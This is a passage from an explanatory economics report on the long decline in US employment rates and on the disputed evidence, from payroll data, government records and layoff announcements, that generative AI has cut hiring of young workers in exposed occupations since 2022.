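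The minimum wage estimate depends more on judgment. The average minimum wage, adjusted for inflation, rose 9.9 percent between 1998 and 2018. Abraham and Kearney calculated a loss of 0.3 to 0.4 points, using one of the larger published estimates of the effect on teenagers and assuming a much smaller effect on adults. They gave this result a weight of one-third because most recent studies had found no effect.

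For imprisonment, they started with 6.5 million former prisoners of working age and assumed that 60 percent had served time because of tougher policies since the 1990s. A Texas study used the random assignment of defendants to courtrooms to estimate how a prison term affects later employment. It found that at least two years in prison lowered the chance of having a job later by 39 percentage points among people who had earned a reasonable living beforehand. But most prisoners had earned little or nothing before, and the estimated effects on them were much smaller, so the estimated national loss was only about 307,000 workers.

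Abraham and Kearney were more confident about which causes were large than about the exact figures, but even the ranking depends on what they could measure. They assigned no loss to computers because the imprecise regional study had found no clear effect on total employment, so the 0.43 points for robots is not an estimate for automation as a whole.

### Why the contributions need not add up

The published contributions add up to 1.74 points, which is 46 percent of the size of the 3.8-point decline. This percentage is not the share of the decline they explain, because the decline is the net result of forces that raised employment and forces that lowered it, and aging alone could account for all of it.

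The causes also affect one another. Suppose 100 people work at a factory. If disability benefits become easier to get, five stop working. If instead imports close the factory, 40 never find another job. If both happen, 70 end up without work, because some people apply for benefits instead of continuing to look for a job.

Without the imports, 65 of those 70 people would have jobs, and without the easier benefits, 30 would. These contributions add up to 95, more than the 70 who lost their jobs. The effects each cause would have had alone add up to only 45. Both calculations are correct, but neither divides the 70 losses into separate shares.

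Abraham and Kearney also use trade and disability benefits as an example of causes that cannot be separated. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on their first draft, questioned whether rising disability was a cause or an effect. The study of examiners is good evidence that benefits led some applicants to stop working, but it does not show why more people applied. Some may have applied because they had lost their jobs.

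A temporary boom can also delay the appearance of job losses. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo found that new housing-related jobs offset almost all of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007. When the housing boom ended, employment fell sharply, and they attributed about 40 percent of the fall from 2007 to 2011 to the decline of manufacturing. Someone looking only at total employment would have thought the losses began with the recession.

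### Opioids and video games

Other explanations are that people became less able or less willing to work. Wages are a rough test of these explanations, because a shortage of workers should raise pay and weaker demand for workers should lower it. A 2012 study by Moffitt found that falling wages could explain much of the decline in men's employment from 1999 to 2007, which points to weaker demand. But some people may also have left the workforce for other reasons.

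Krueger, who had estimated the computer premium in the 1990s, later found that participation had fallen more in counties where doctors prescribed more opioid painkillers. If the prescriptions caused that difference, their growth from 1999 to 2015 could account for about 20 percent of the fall in participation among men aged 25 to 54. But the cause could also run the other way, because losing a job can lead to drug use. Declining industries might also involve more heavy physical work, which can cause injuries that lead to prescriptions.

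Studies that used instruments to separate these possibilities reached different results. Harris and colleagues used the concentration of doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of opioids, and found that the drugs reduced employment. Currie, Jin and Schnell used prescriptions to people aged 65 and over to predict prescriptions to younger adults in the same county. They found that prescriptions had no effect on men's employment and a small positive effect on women's. Both instruments could fail if poor local health raises prescriptions and keeps people from working. Another study found that opioid use rose most where manufacturing had suffered most, so some of the damage attributed to opioids in Krueger's comparison may have begun with lost factory jobs.

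The evidence on video games is less direct. Aguiar and colleagues found that men aged 21 to 30 had about 2.5 more hours of leisure a week in 2012–15 than in 2004–07, and spent 1.9 of those hours on gaming and other recreational computer use. Men who lose their jobs for any reason have more time to play, so the researchers estimated how much gaming normally rises with leisure and treated growth beyond that as a sign that games had become more attractive. They concluded that better games could explain 23 to 46 percent of the fall in young men's working hours between 2004 and 2015.

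This estimate relies heavily on the model because better games reached the whole country, so there was no unaffected region to compare. Older men could buy the same games and their wages had followed a similar course, but their employment fell by less. Young men may have been more drawn to games, or their families may have become more willing to support them. The share of jobless men in their twenties who lived with a parent or close relative rose from 46 percent in 2000–2003 to 67 percent in 2012–15. Living with family could have made it easier not to work, but more of these men could also have lived with family because they couldn't find work.

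Abraham and Kearney gave no figure for opioids or games. They also left out occupational licensing, child care and people's declining willingness to move, because the evidence was too weak to show how much each had affected total employment.

### The structural debate after 2008

The recession that began in 2007 revived the 1960s dispute over whether high unemployment was structural or caused by weak demand. Politicians from both parties blamed a lack of skills. In *Race against the Machine* (2011), Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that hiring had been slow to recover partly because digital technology was advancing faster than many workers could adapt.

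Jaimovich and Siu noted that firms tended to cut routine jobs during recessions and that, since the 1980s, those jobs had not come back afterward. Displaced workers needed time to move into other occupations, which could explain why output recovered before employment. Graetz and Michaels tested this explanation in 71 recessions across 17 other developed countries, where technology was also replacing routine work. Employment there had not recovered more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with more routine work or more robots. This makes technology a less likely explanation for the slow American recoveries, but does not rule out a different effect in the United States.

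Much of the debate over skills concerned the Beveridge curve, which plots job vacancies against unemployment. Employers usually have few vacancies when many people are looking for work. After 2009, there were more vacancies at a given unemployment rate than before, which could mean that the unemployed lacked the skills employers wanted. But vacancies can also stay open longer because employers are in no hurry to fill them, and Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger found some evidence that employers were recruiting less intensively.

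Şahin and colleagues looked for mismatch directly by comparing the occupations and industries of vacant jobs with those where unemployed people had last worked. They found that mismatch may have risen during the recession, but that any increase was short-lived. This comparison can exaggerate mismatch, because employers also hire people from other firms and people who have not been looking for work. By 2018, vacancies and unemployment had returned to their old relationship, which is strong evidence against a lasting loss of suitable workers.

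A fall in demand can lower employment for years. Yagan found that areas where unemployment rose by an extra percentage point in 2007–09 still had employment rates 0.3 points lower in 2015. Long-term unemployment may have made people harder to employ, or local demand may have stayed weak. Either way, an employment rate that remains low for years does not show that technology caused the decline.

### The prime-age recovery

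Because retirement strongly affects the overall ratio, economists often look at people of prime working age, from 25 to 54. This group excludes most retired people and many college students, as the blog The Dangerous Economist (2025) explained. The overall and prime-age measures have since moved in different directions.

| Period | Employment ratio, all adults | Employment ratio, ages 25–54 |
|---|---|---|
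| 1999 | 64.3% | 81.4% |
| 2016 | 59.7% | 77.9% |
| 2018 | 60.4% | 79.4% |
| December 2025 | 59.7% | 80.7% |

The overall employment ratio was the same in December 2025 as in 2016, but prime-age employment had recovered 2.8 of the 3.5 points it had lost. The last overall figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the last prime-age figure comes from Scheid (2026).

Much of this recovery came before the pandemic. By 2019, about 80 percent of prime-age adults had jobs, and their participation rate had risen from about 81 percent in 2015 to 82.5 percent. The pandemic then cut the overall employment ratio from 61.2 percent in February 2020 to 51.3 percent in April, according to YCharts' *US Employment-population Ratio*, but the prime-age recovery later resumed. By early 2026, prime-age participation was at its highest in nearly 25 years, according to Scheid's *'Prime-age' Americans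 in workforce rise to 25-year high as jobs picture darkens* (2026).

The use of robots and software did not fall during these years, so the recovery is strong evidence against the claim that technology had left millions of prime-age Americans unemployable. It also shows that part of the decline up to 2016 was temporary. Abraham and Kearney first calculated that falling employment among people under 55 had lowered the overall ratio by 3.7 points by 2016. Two years later, the figure was 2.7 points, although their estimates of the effects of imports and robots had changed little. The 2016 figure probably included some lingering weakness from the recession.

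The recovery does not refute the studies of imports and robots, because other industries can hire enough people to raise total employment even if the studies' estimates are right. Better video games did not prevent the recovery, but employment might have risen further without them.

The figures for late 2026 are harder to interpret. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives an overall employment ratio of 59.3 percent and a participation rate of 61.8 percent for November. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent that month because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. One economist took the November jobs report as a sign of full employment, and another called it shockingly weak.

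Aging probably explains only a small part of the recent fall in participation. The rate fell by half a percentage point between January and August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation August 2026* (2026). At its average pace from 1999 to 2018, aging would have lowered the employment ratio by about 0.1 points in seven months. The rest of the drop could reflect weaker demand or people choosing to stop working, and the national totals do not show which.

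### Workers without degrees

The prime-age ratio can also hide problems, because that group's makeup has changed. Among people aged 25 to 34, the employment rate fell by 5.9 percentage points between 1999 and 2018 for high school graduates without further education, but by only 1.3 points for college graduates. The overall rate for this age group fell by 2 points, partly because the share with a college degree rose from about 29 to 39 percent. If the educational mix had stayed as it was in 1999, the rate would have fallen by about 3.8 points.

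That adjustment may exaggerate how much less-educated workers' prospects worsened. As more people earn degrees, those without them may increasingly be people who would have had trouble finding work anyway. Their average employment rate could then fall even if employers treated every individual as before.

Men with only a high school education shared in the early recovery. Among those aged 25 to 34, 89.2 percent had jobs in 1999, 79.6 percent in 2016 and 82.3 percent in 2018. They regained more than a quarter of the loss in two years, which suggests that weak demand had kept some of them out of work, but most of the loss remained in 2018.

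The later national recovery does not show whether these men regained the rest, because a combined employment rate close to that of 1999 can include more women with jobs and fewer men. Prime-age women's participation reached record highs in 2023 and 2024, while men's remained below its 1999 level. The recovery also does not show whether the factory workers who lost their jobs in the 2000s ever returned to work, because many have since turned 55 and no longer count in the prime-age figures.

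## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs since 2022

The prime-age figures leave out people under 25, who are at the center of the argument over whether generative AI has already reduced employment in the United States. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Payroll records show that since then, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in occupations where AI could do much of the work and risen in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this change AI caused, because rising interest rates, the end of a pandemic hiring boom and the spread of remote work affected many of the same occupations in the same years.

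### How researchers score exposure to AI

Most of these studies use a 2024 score by Eloundou and colleagues that estimates what AI could do, based on the tasks that the Labor Department's O*NET database lists for each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if the model would need additional software to do so. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare this score with a newer one from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The newer score reflects how people actually use AI. It starts from the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues judged feasible, but includes only those that come up often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task counts in full if Claude does it alone, and as half if a person and Claude work on it together.

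Suppose an occupation has ten tasks that take equal time. A model could speed up four of them by itself and four more with extra software, but would be little help with the last two. The feasibility score is (4 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.6. If people regularly use Claude for three of the eight feasible tasks and hand over only one of those completely, the score for observed use is (1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.2.

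Neither score shows whether a particular employer uses AI, or whether customers would buy more of the work if it became cheaper. Anthropic's score also isn't an independent check on the other, since both rely on the same list of feasible tasks.

A bigger difficulty is that highly exposed occupations share many other traits. When Frank and colleagues averaged exposure scores over broad groups of occupations, construction had the lowest (0.07) and computing and mathematics the highest (0.74). Programmers also differ from construction workers in schooling, employers and chances of working from home. Any shock that affects offices differently from building sites can therefore look like an effect of AI.

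### A widening gap in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the feasibility score and divided them into fifths.

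Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, 100 jobs would have become 110. Instead they became 89:

shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19 percent.

About half of the shortfall therefore reflects jobs that were never added rather than jobs that were lost. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19 percent.

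Experienced workers in exposed occupations did not fall behind in this way. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Even among people aged 22 to 25, gains in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses, so the group's total employment fell by only 2 percent.

Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mostly work with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern. Young workers' losses were also largest in the states that use Claude most. But tasks that are easy to hand to a machine may also be easy to send abroad or postpone in a slowdown, and those states may have more of the technology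 firms that overhired during the pandemic.

Later data show no recovery. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found that employment of young workers fell by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. In October 2026, the Lab reported that the decline was still deepening. But its figures for the latest year also show that employment of young women fell by 3.6 percent in the least exposed occupations, compared with 5.4 percent in the most exposed. Employment of young men rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed occupations and fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed. Something other than AI therefore seems to be hurting young women's employment as well.

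### What a hiring slowdown does to the youngest group

The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations shrank because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed people. In the payroll data, these workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations, so the gap between the two groups came from hiring. A Federal Reserve study, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found few signs of layoffs. The main change it found was that fewer people moved directly from outside the workforce into these jobs.

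Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that such a narrow age group will shrink whenever hiring slows, whatever the reason. Both are economists at Google, which has a stake in the question because it sells AI products. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, the number aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Other age groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

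A milder slowdown takes longer to have its full effect. Suppose an occupation has 25 workers at each age from 22 to 25, hires only 22-year-olds, and permanently cuts its hiring from 25 people a year to 20.

| Year | People hired | Workers aged 22–25 at the end of the year | Hires as a share of workers at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| 1 | 20 | 95 | 20% |
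| 2 | 20 | 90 | 21% |
| 3 | 20 | 85 | 22% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 24% |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 25% |

The group keeps shrinking for four years after a single cut. So the real shortfall's growth from 15 to 19 percent does not prove that its cause was getting stronger, though it suggests that hiring had not recovered.

In a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used government records to study workers aged 22 to 24. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the smaller number of hires was divided by a smaller number of young workers, as in the last column of the example.

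The arithmetic also weakens the argument that AI must be responsible because older workers escaped the decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, which fits a general slowdown better than the replacement of beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new hires, so aging is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though these comparisons still cannot show why employers cut hiring.

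### Testing the rival causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than AI. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers only firms that were in the data continuously from January 2018.

| Held constant | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
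|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | 8.0 points |

The last estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is compatible with no gap or a gap of 19 points. Each of the other rows is only as reliable as the measure it holds constant, and the measure for interest rates is especially doubtful.

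### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and raised them faster than at any time in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April of that year and then fell sharply. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations were in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these industries as especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

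They also doubt that companies could have replaced workers with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the early decline in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch its version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August, and at the end of the year fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

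Frank and colleagues tested the timing with monthly unemployment insurance claims through October 2025. When they ignored interest rates, unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise greatly after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the additional post-release effect was no longer statistically significant, and including it barely improved the model's fit.

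This is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the deterioration, but weaker evidence that interest rates explain all of it. The policy rate was near zero until March 2022 and stayed well above zero afterward, so the period of higher rates overlaps almost entirely with the period after ChatGPT, and a regression cannot easily separate their effects. Frank and colleagues add that unemployment risk in exposed occupations stopped worsening after the release, whereas a growing effect of AI should have kept raising it. But their claims data cover workers of all ages and leave out most people looking for a first job, so a problem confined to entry-level hiring could go undetected.

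To address the gap in the claims data, the researchers also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier classes had, and the difference began before late 2022. The profiles track job starts only through December 2024, so they don't cover the two most recent years.

The Stanford economists replied to the interest-rate argument in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which used estimates by Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy. AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive than others on average, partly because construction is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations did worse than average both in occupations with low sensitivity and in those with high sensitivity.

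Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same research by Zens and colleagues for the opposite purpose, because it found that monetary policy has a greater effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. That finding predates ChatGPT, however, and language models may automate different tasks than older machines did. The estimates are also limited as a reply because they come from changes in interest rates before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, and may not reflect how software firms and banks responded in 2022. If they measure sensitivity to interest rates badly, holding that sensitivity constant will barely change the gap, even if interest rates caused much of it.

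In the February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that after adjusting for changes in total employment at each firm, the decline for young workers in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. A later start fits better with the slow adoption of AI, but it also makes the steep early losses poor evidence of AI's effect. In August, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised study, acknowledged that the firm-adjusted estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of method, so the 2024 date is uncertain.

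Tucker instead estimated how each industry responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Industries highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive. By this estimate, policy changes through 2023 could account for at most a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment up to mid-2025. Meng and Chen, using their own measure, could not rule out a role for monetary policy.

Interest rates therefore probably contributed to the early slowdown in hiring, but they explain 2025 and 2026 less convincingly. Rates held steady and then fell, so if they had been the main cause, hiring should have begun to recover. Employers may have been slow to respond, but that becomes less plausible the longer the gap widens.

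### The pandemic boom, software taxes and remote work

Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations rose relative to that in the least exposed occupations, peaking in mid-2020 at about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. Much of this rise was probably due to lockdowns, which closed restaurants and shops while office staff could work from home, rather than to overhiring. By mid-2026, relative employment had fallen about 30 points from its peak.

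The first 13 points of that fall only returned exposed occupations to their old position, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 took them below it. Companies that had hired too many people during the boom might recruit unusually few for a while afterward, which could explain some of the further decline. Overhiring is a less likely explanation for the gap still widening more than three years later.

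A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made developers more expensive to employ, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and software development in the year they paid for it. But leaving out all computer occupations hardly changed the estimated gap, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. The tax change may help explain why young programmers lost jobs, but not why young workers in customer service and office work did too.

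Remote work is harder to dismiss. Beginners who rarely meet experienced colleagues may be harder to train, which would make employers less willing to hire them. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the falling share of junior workers among new hires in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work, but it reduced their gap by only about 3 points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as receptionist, bookkeeping clerk and bank teller. Tellers are a doubtful example, because online banking had been reducing their numbers for years.

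When the Stanford economists followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of junior hires. The Stanford team used payroll records with each worker's age, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements with an estimate of each job's seniority. Until someone explains why the results differ, remote work remains a serious rival explanation.

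### Education

Only the adjustment for education makes a large difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates' occupations did badly. If school closures left recent graduates less prepared, or if demand for graduates fell for some reason other than AI, ignoring education would lead researchers to attribute losses to AI that had other causes. But language models may be best at what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. In that case graduates' occupations did badly because of AI, and adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure.

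The data do little to show which explanation is right. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so it contains no match for exposed occupations where most workers are graduates. The gap also appears among occupations with few graduates, so problems with college education can't be the whole explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

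### How well the payroll sample represents the country

ADP's customers in the sample are larger than average and employ relatively more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against 2022 to 2024 data from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau.

| Jobs included | Payroll data | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
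| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

These figures compare young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The two sources give similar results for industries that employ many office workers, but nationally the gap is small and its margin of error includes zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain some of the discrepancy. Counting respondents without weighting them gives a national gap of 4.7 points.

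Young people who could not find exposed jobs at large companies may also have found them in hospitals, schools or government. Similarly, after the telephone cutovers, young women who would once have become operators took other jobs. The payroll sample would include the lost openings but miss many of the jobs young people took instead. The 19 percent shortfall is therefore a poor estimate of how many young Americans are out of work because of AI, even if AI caused all of it.

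Nationally, unemployment has also risen among young people who tend to work in jobs that have little to do with AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, the unemployment rate for people aged 15 to 18 rose by 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent college graduates. Three-quarters of employed teenagers worked in food service and accommodation, retail, entertainment or health care, and no more than 8 percent worked in the occupations most exposed to AI.

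AI is very unlikely to have caused most of the teenagers' difficulties, so it may not have caused the graduates' either. But the comparison does not rule out an additional effect on graduates. The share of teenagers with jobs rose far above its old level after the pandemic and has since fallen back to it, while the share for people aged 22 to 25 barely recovered before falling again. A broad slowdown in hiring could have hurt both groups, and AI could have made it worse in some occupations.

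### ChatGPT's release as a starting date

Many studies treat November 2022 as the date AI arrived and compare what happened before and after it, but the evidence points to several different dates for when young workers' troubles began.

| Evidence | When exposed jobs began to weaken |
|---|---|
| Unemployment claims at all ages (Frank and colleagues) | Early 2022 |
| Job postings at all levels (Iscenko and Curto Millet) | Spring 2022 |
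| Graduates entering exposed occupations (Frank and colleagues) | Before late 2022, starting with the class of 2021 |
| Hires aged 22 to 24 (Tucker) | Immediately after ChatGPT's release, with some changes around the start of the pandemic |
| Payroll employment at ages 22 to 25, adjusted for changes at each firm (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2024 |

Tucker's result is the best evidence for a sudden effect. Hiring of young workers fell abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries, including hiring to replace people who had left. The sudden drop is also hard to explain, because few companies could have reorganized their work around a new chatbot within a few months.

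Frank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's release changed public awareness far more than it changed what AI could do. The length of tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. A study with a single starting date treats AI as equally capable throughout the period, even though a model from late 2022 could replace much less work than one from 2026.

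Suppose AI has no effect on hiring in 2023, reduces it by 3 percent in 2024, and reduces it by 12 percent in 2025. A study that estimates one effect for all three years would find the average, a reduction of 5 percent. If hiring fell in 2023, the study would attribute losses to AI that had other causes, and its estimate for 2025 would be less than half the true effect.

Employers may also cut hiring before a technology is ready, which would violate the assumption of no anticipation, but the evidence for this is thin. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe it could automate more office work but did not change their hiring plans. Anticipation is also unlikely to explain what happened in early 2022. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot became publicly available that June, but it would not have led employers to cut back on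 legal or administrative staff.

An early decline is therefore good evidence against AI as the initial cause. It is much weaker evidence about AI's role in later years, when models were more capable and more companies used them. To date AI's effects properly, researchers would need to know when each employer began using it, and studies that attempt this have reached conflicting results.

### The same pattern after earlier recessions

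Meng and Chen asked whether young workers in these jobs had fallen behind before generative AI existed. They used the same type of government records as Tucker to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 in 21 states. The table shows changes in the logarithm of employment from the year ending in September 2022 to the end of 2025. When these changes are small, they are close to percentage changes. The figure for older workers in other industries is calculated from the other three figures and the published total.

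| | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −0.143 | +0.082 |
| Ages 35–44 | +0.023 | +0.070 |

Young workers in exposed industries fell behind other young workers by 0.225, but older workers in exposed industries also fell behind, by 0.047. Subtracting the second gap from the first removes whatever held back exposed industries at both ages:

(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.070) = −0.178.

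That is a relative decline of about 16 percent. The same calculation gives −0.168 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and −0.193 for the recession of 2008–09. A gap of this size can evidently open without generative AI, which makes it much harder to argue that the recent pattern is too distinctive to have another cause.

The recent decline may not have had the same cause as the earlier ones. In both recessions, exposed industries lost both young and older workers. This time the estimate for older workers is slightly positive, though that could be due to chance. The recent gap was also unusually large compared with other periods of growth. Young workers in exposed industries have fared about as badly as they did after a recession, even though the economy was not in one, and AI is one of several possible reasons.

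Other tests make the result look less secure. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the reassignments gave a gap at least as large as the real one. In the monthly household survey, which records occupations, the national estimate was −0.127, but it shrank to −0.020 and could not be distinguished from zero when every combination of occupation, state and month counted equally.

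### Graduates looking for work in 2026

If AI's effect has grown with its capabilities, it should be clearest among the newest graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left school. They looked at June, July and August, when many graduates start looking for work and the group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

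Unemployment among these graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase. Unemployment was somewhat related to how easily an occupation's work could be done remotely, which gives that rival explanation some further support.

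These results count against a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects in 2026, but not necessarily against a slow decline in exposed jobs. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not reflect the change. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, and young workers in exposed occupations were already losing ground for most of that period. If AI had been gradually reducing their opportunities since 2024, the baseline would already include some of the damage.

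## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Payroll data can show that employers are hiring fewer young workers for jobs exposed to AI, but not why. News reports therefore often rely on employers' explanations, especially those given in layoff announcements. Most published totals of layoffs attributed to AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies pay to help laid-off staff find new work. It has tracked AI as a separate reason for layoffs since 2023.

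### How Challenger counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) sorts the year's announced job cuts under 28 headings. The firm's researchers use public statements and government filings, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The counts under the headings add up exactly to the total, so each job counts under only one, even if the employer had several reasons. Closings, restructuring and cost-cutting made up a third of the 2025 total, and these headings describe what a company did more than why it did it. If a company reorganized because software had taken over some of its work, its cuts could appear under restructuring or under AI, depending on how it worded the announcement.

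| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The May figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) and the later ones from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). AI's share rose partly because total job cuts fell. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts tied to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal government. Excluding them raises AI's 2025 share to only 6 percent, so most of the increase remains.

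The job cuts that employers attribute to AI are small compared with official estimates of job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) estimates that 5.2 million people left their jobs in October 2026, including 1.6 million who were laid off or discharged. The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month, equal to 0.8 percent of October's layoffs and discharges and 0.25 percent of all that month's separations.

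But Challenger records only a small part of all layoffs. The cuts it recorded in 2026, for all reasons, averaged about 63,000 a month, or 4 percent of October's layoffs, and nobody collects reasons for the rest. The monthly total of layoffs caused by AI is 13,000 if AI caused none of the others, and about 330,000 if it caused the same share of them as of the announced cuts. The higher figure is almost certainly too high, because technology companies account for 26 percent of announced cuts and a much smaller share of employment, but Challenger's count cannot narrow the range.

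Announced cuts also don't always lead to layoffs. Some companies abandon their plans, and others meet them through early retirement or spread them over several years. The official count of layoffs in October was 324,000 lower than a year earlier, although announcements citing AI had more than doubled over the year. This is evidence against a large wave of AI layoffs on top of the usual number, but there may still have been a smaller increase if layoffs for other reasons fell by more.

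### Changes in wording

HR Dive reported that in the first half of 2025, employers attributed about 20,000 job cuts to technology but only 75 of them explicitly to AI. Challenger suspected that some of the cuts labeled "technological update" were really due to AI. By the end of the year, that category had barely grown, to 20,219, while the AI category had risen from 75 to 54,836. Companies may have started replacing many more people with AI in the second half of the year, but they had also changed how they described their cuts.

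The monthly swings are another reason for doubt. Cuts attributed to AI fell by 97 percent between May and October 2026, then rose more than sixteenfold in November. Employers' use of AI cannot have changed that much, so the monthly figure mostly reflects which large companies announced cuts and what reasons they gave.

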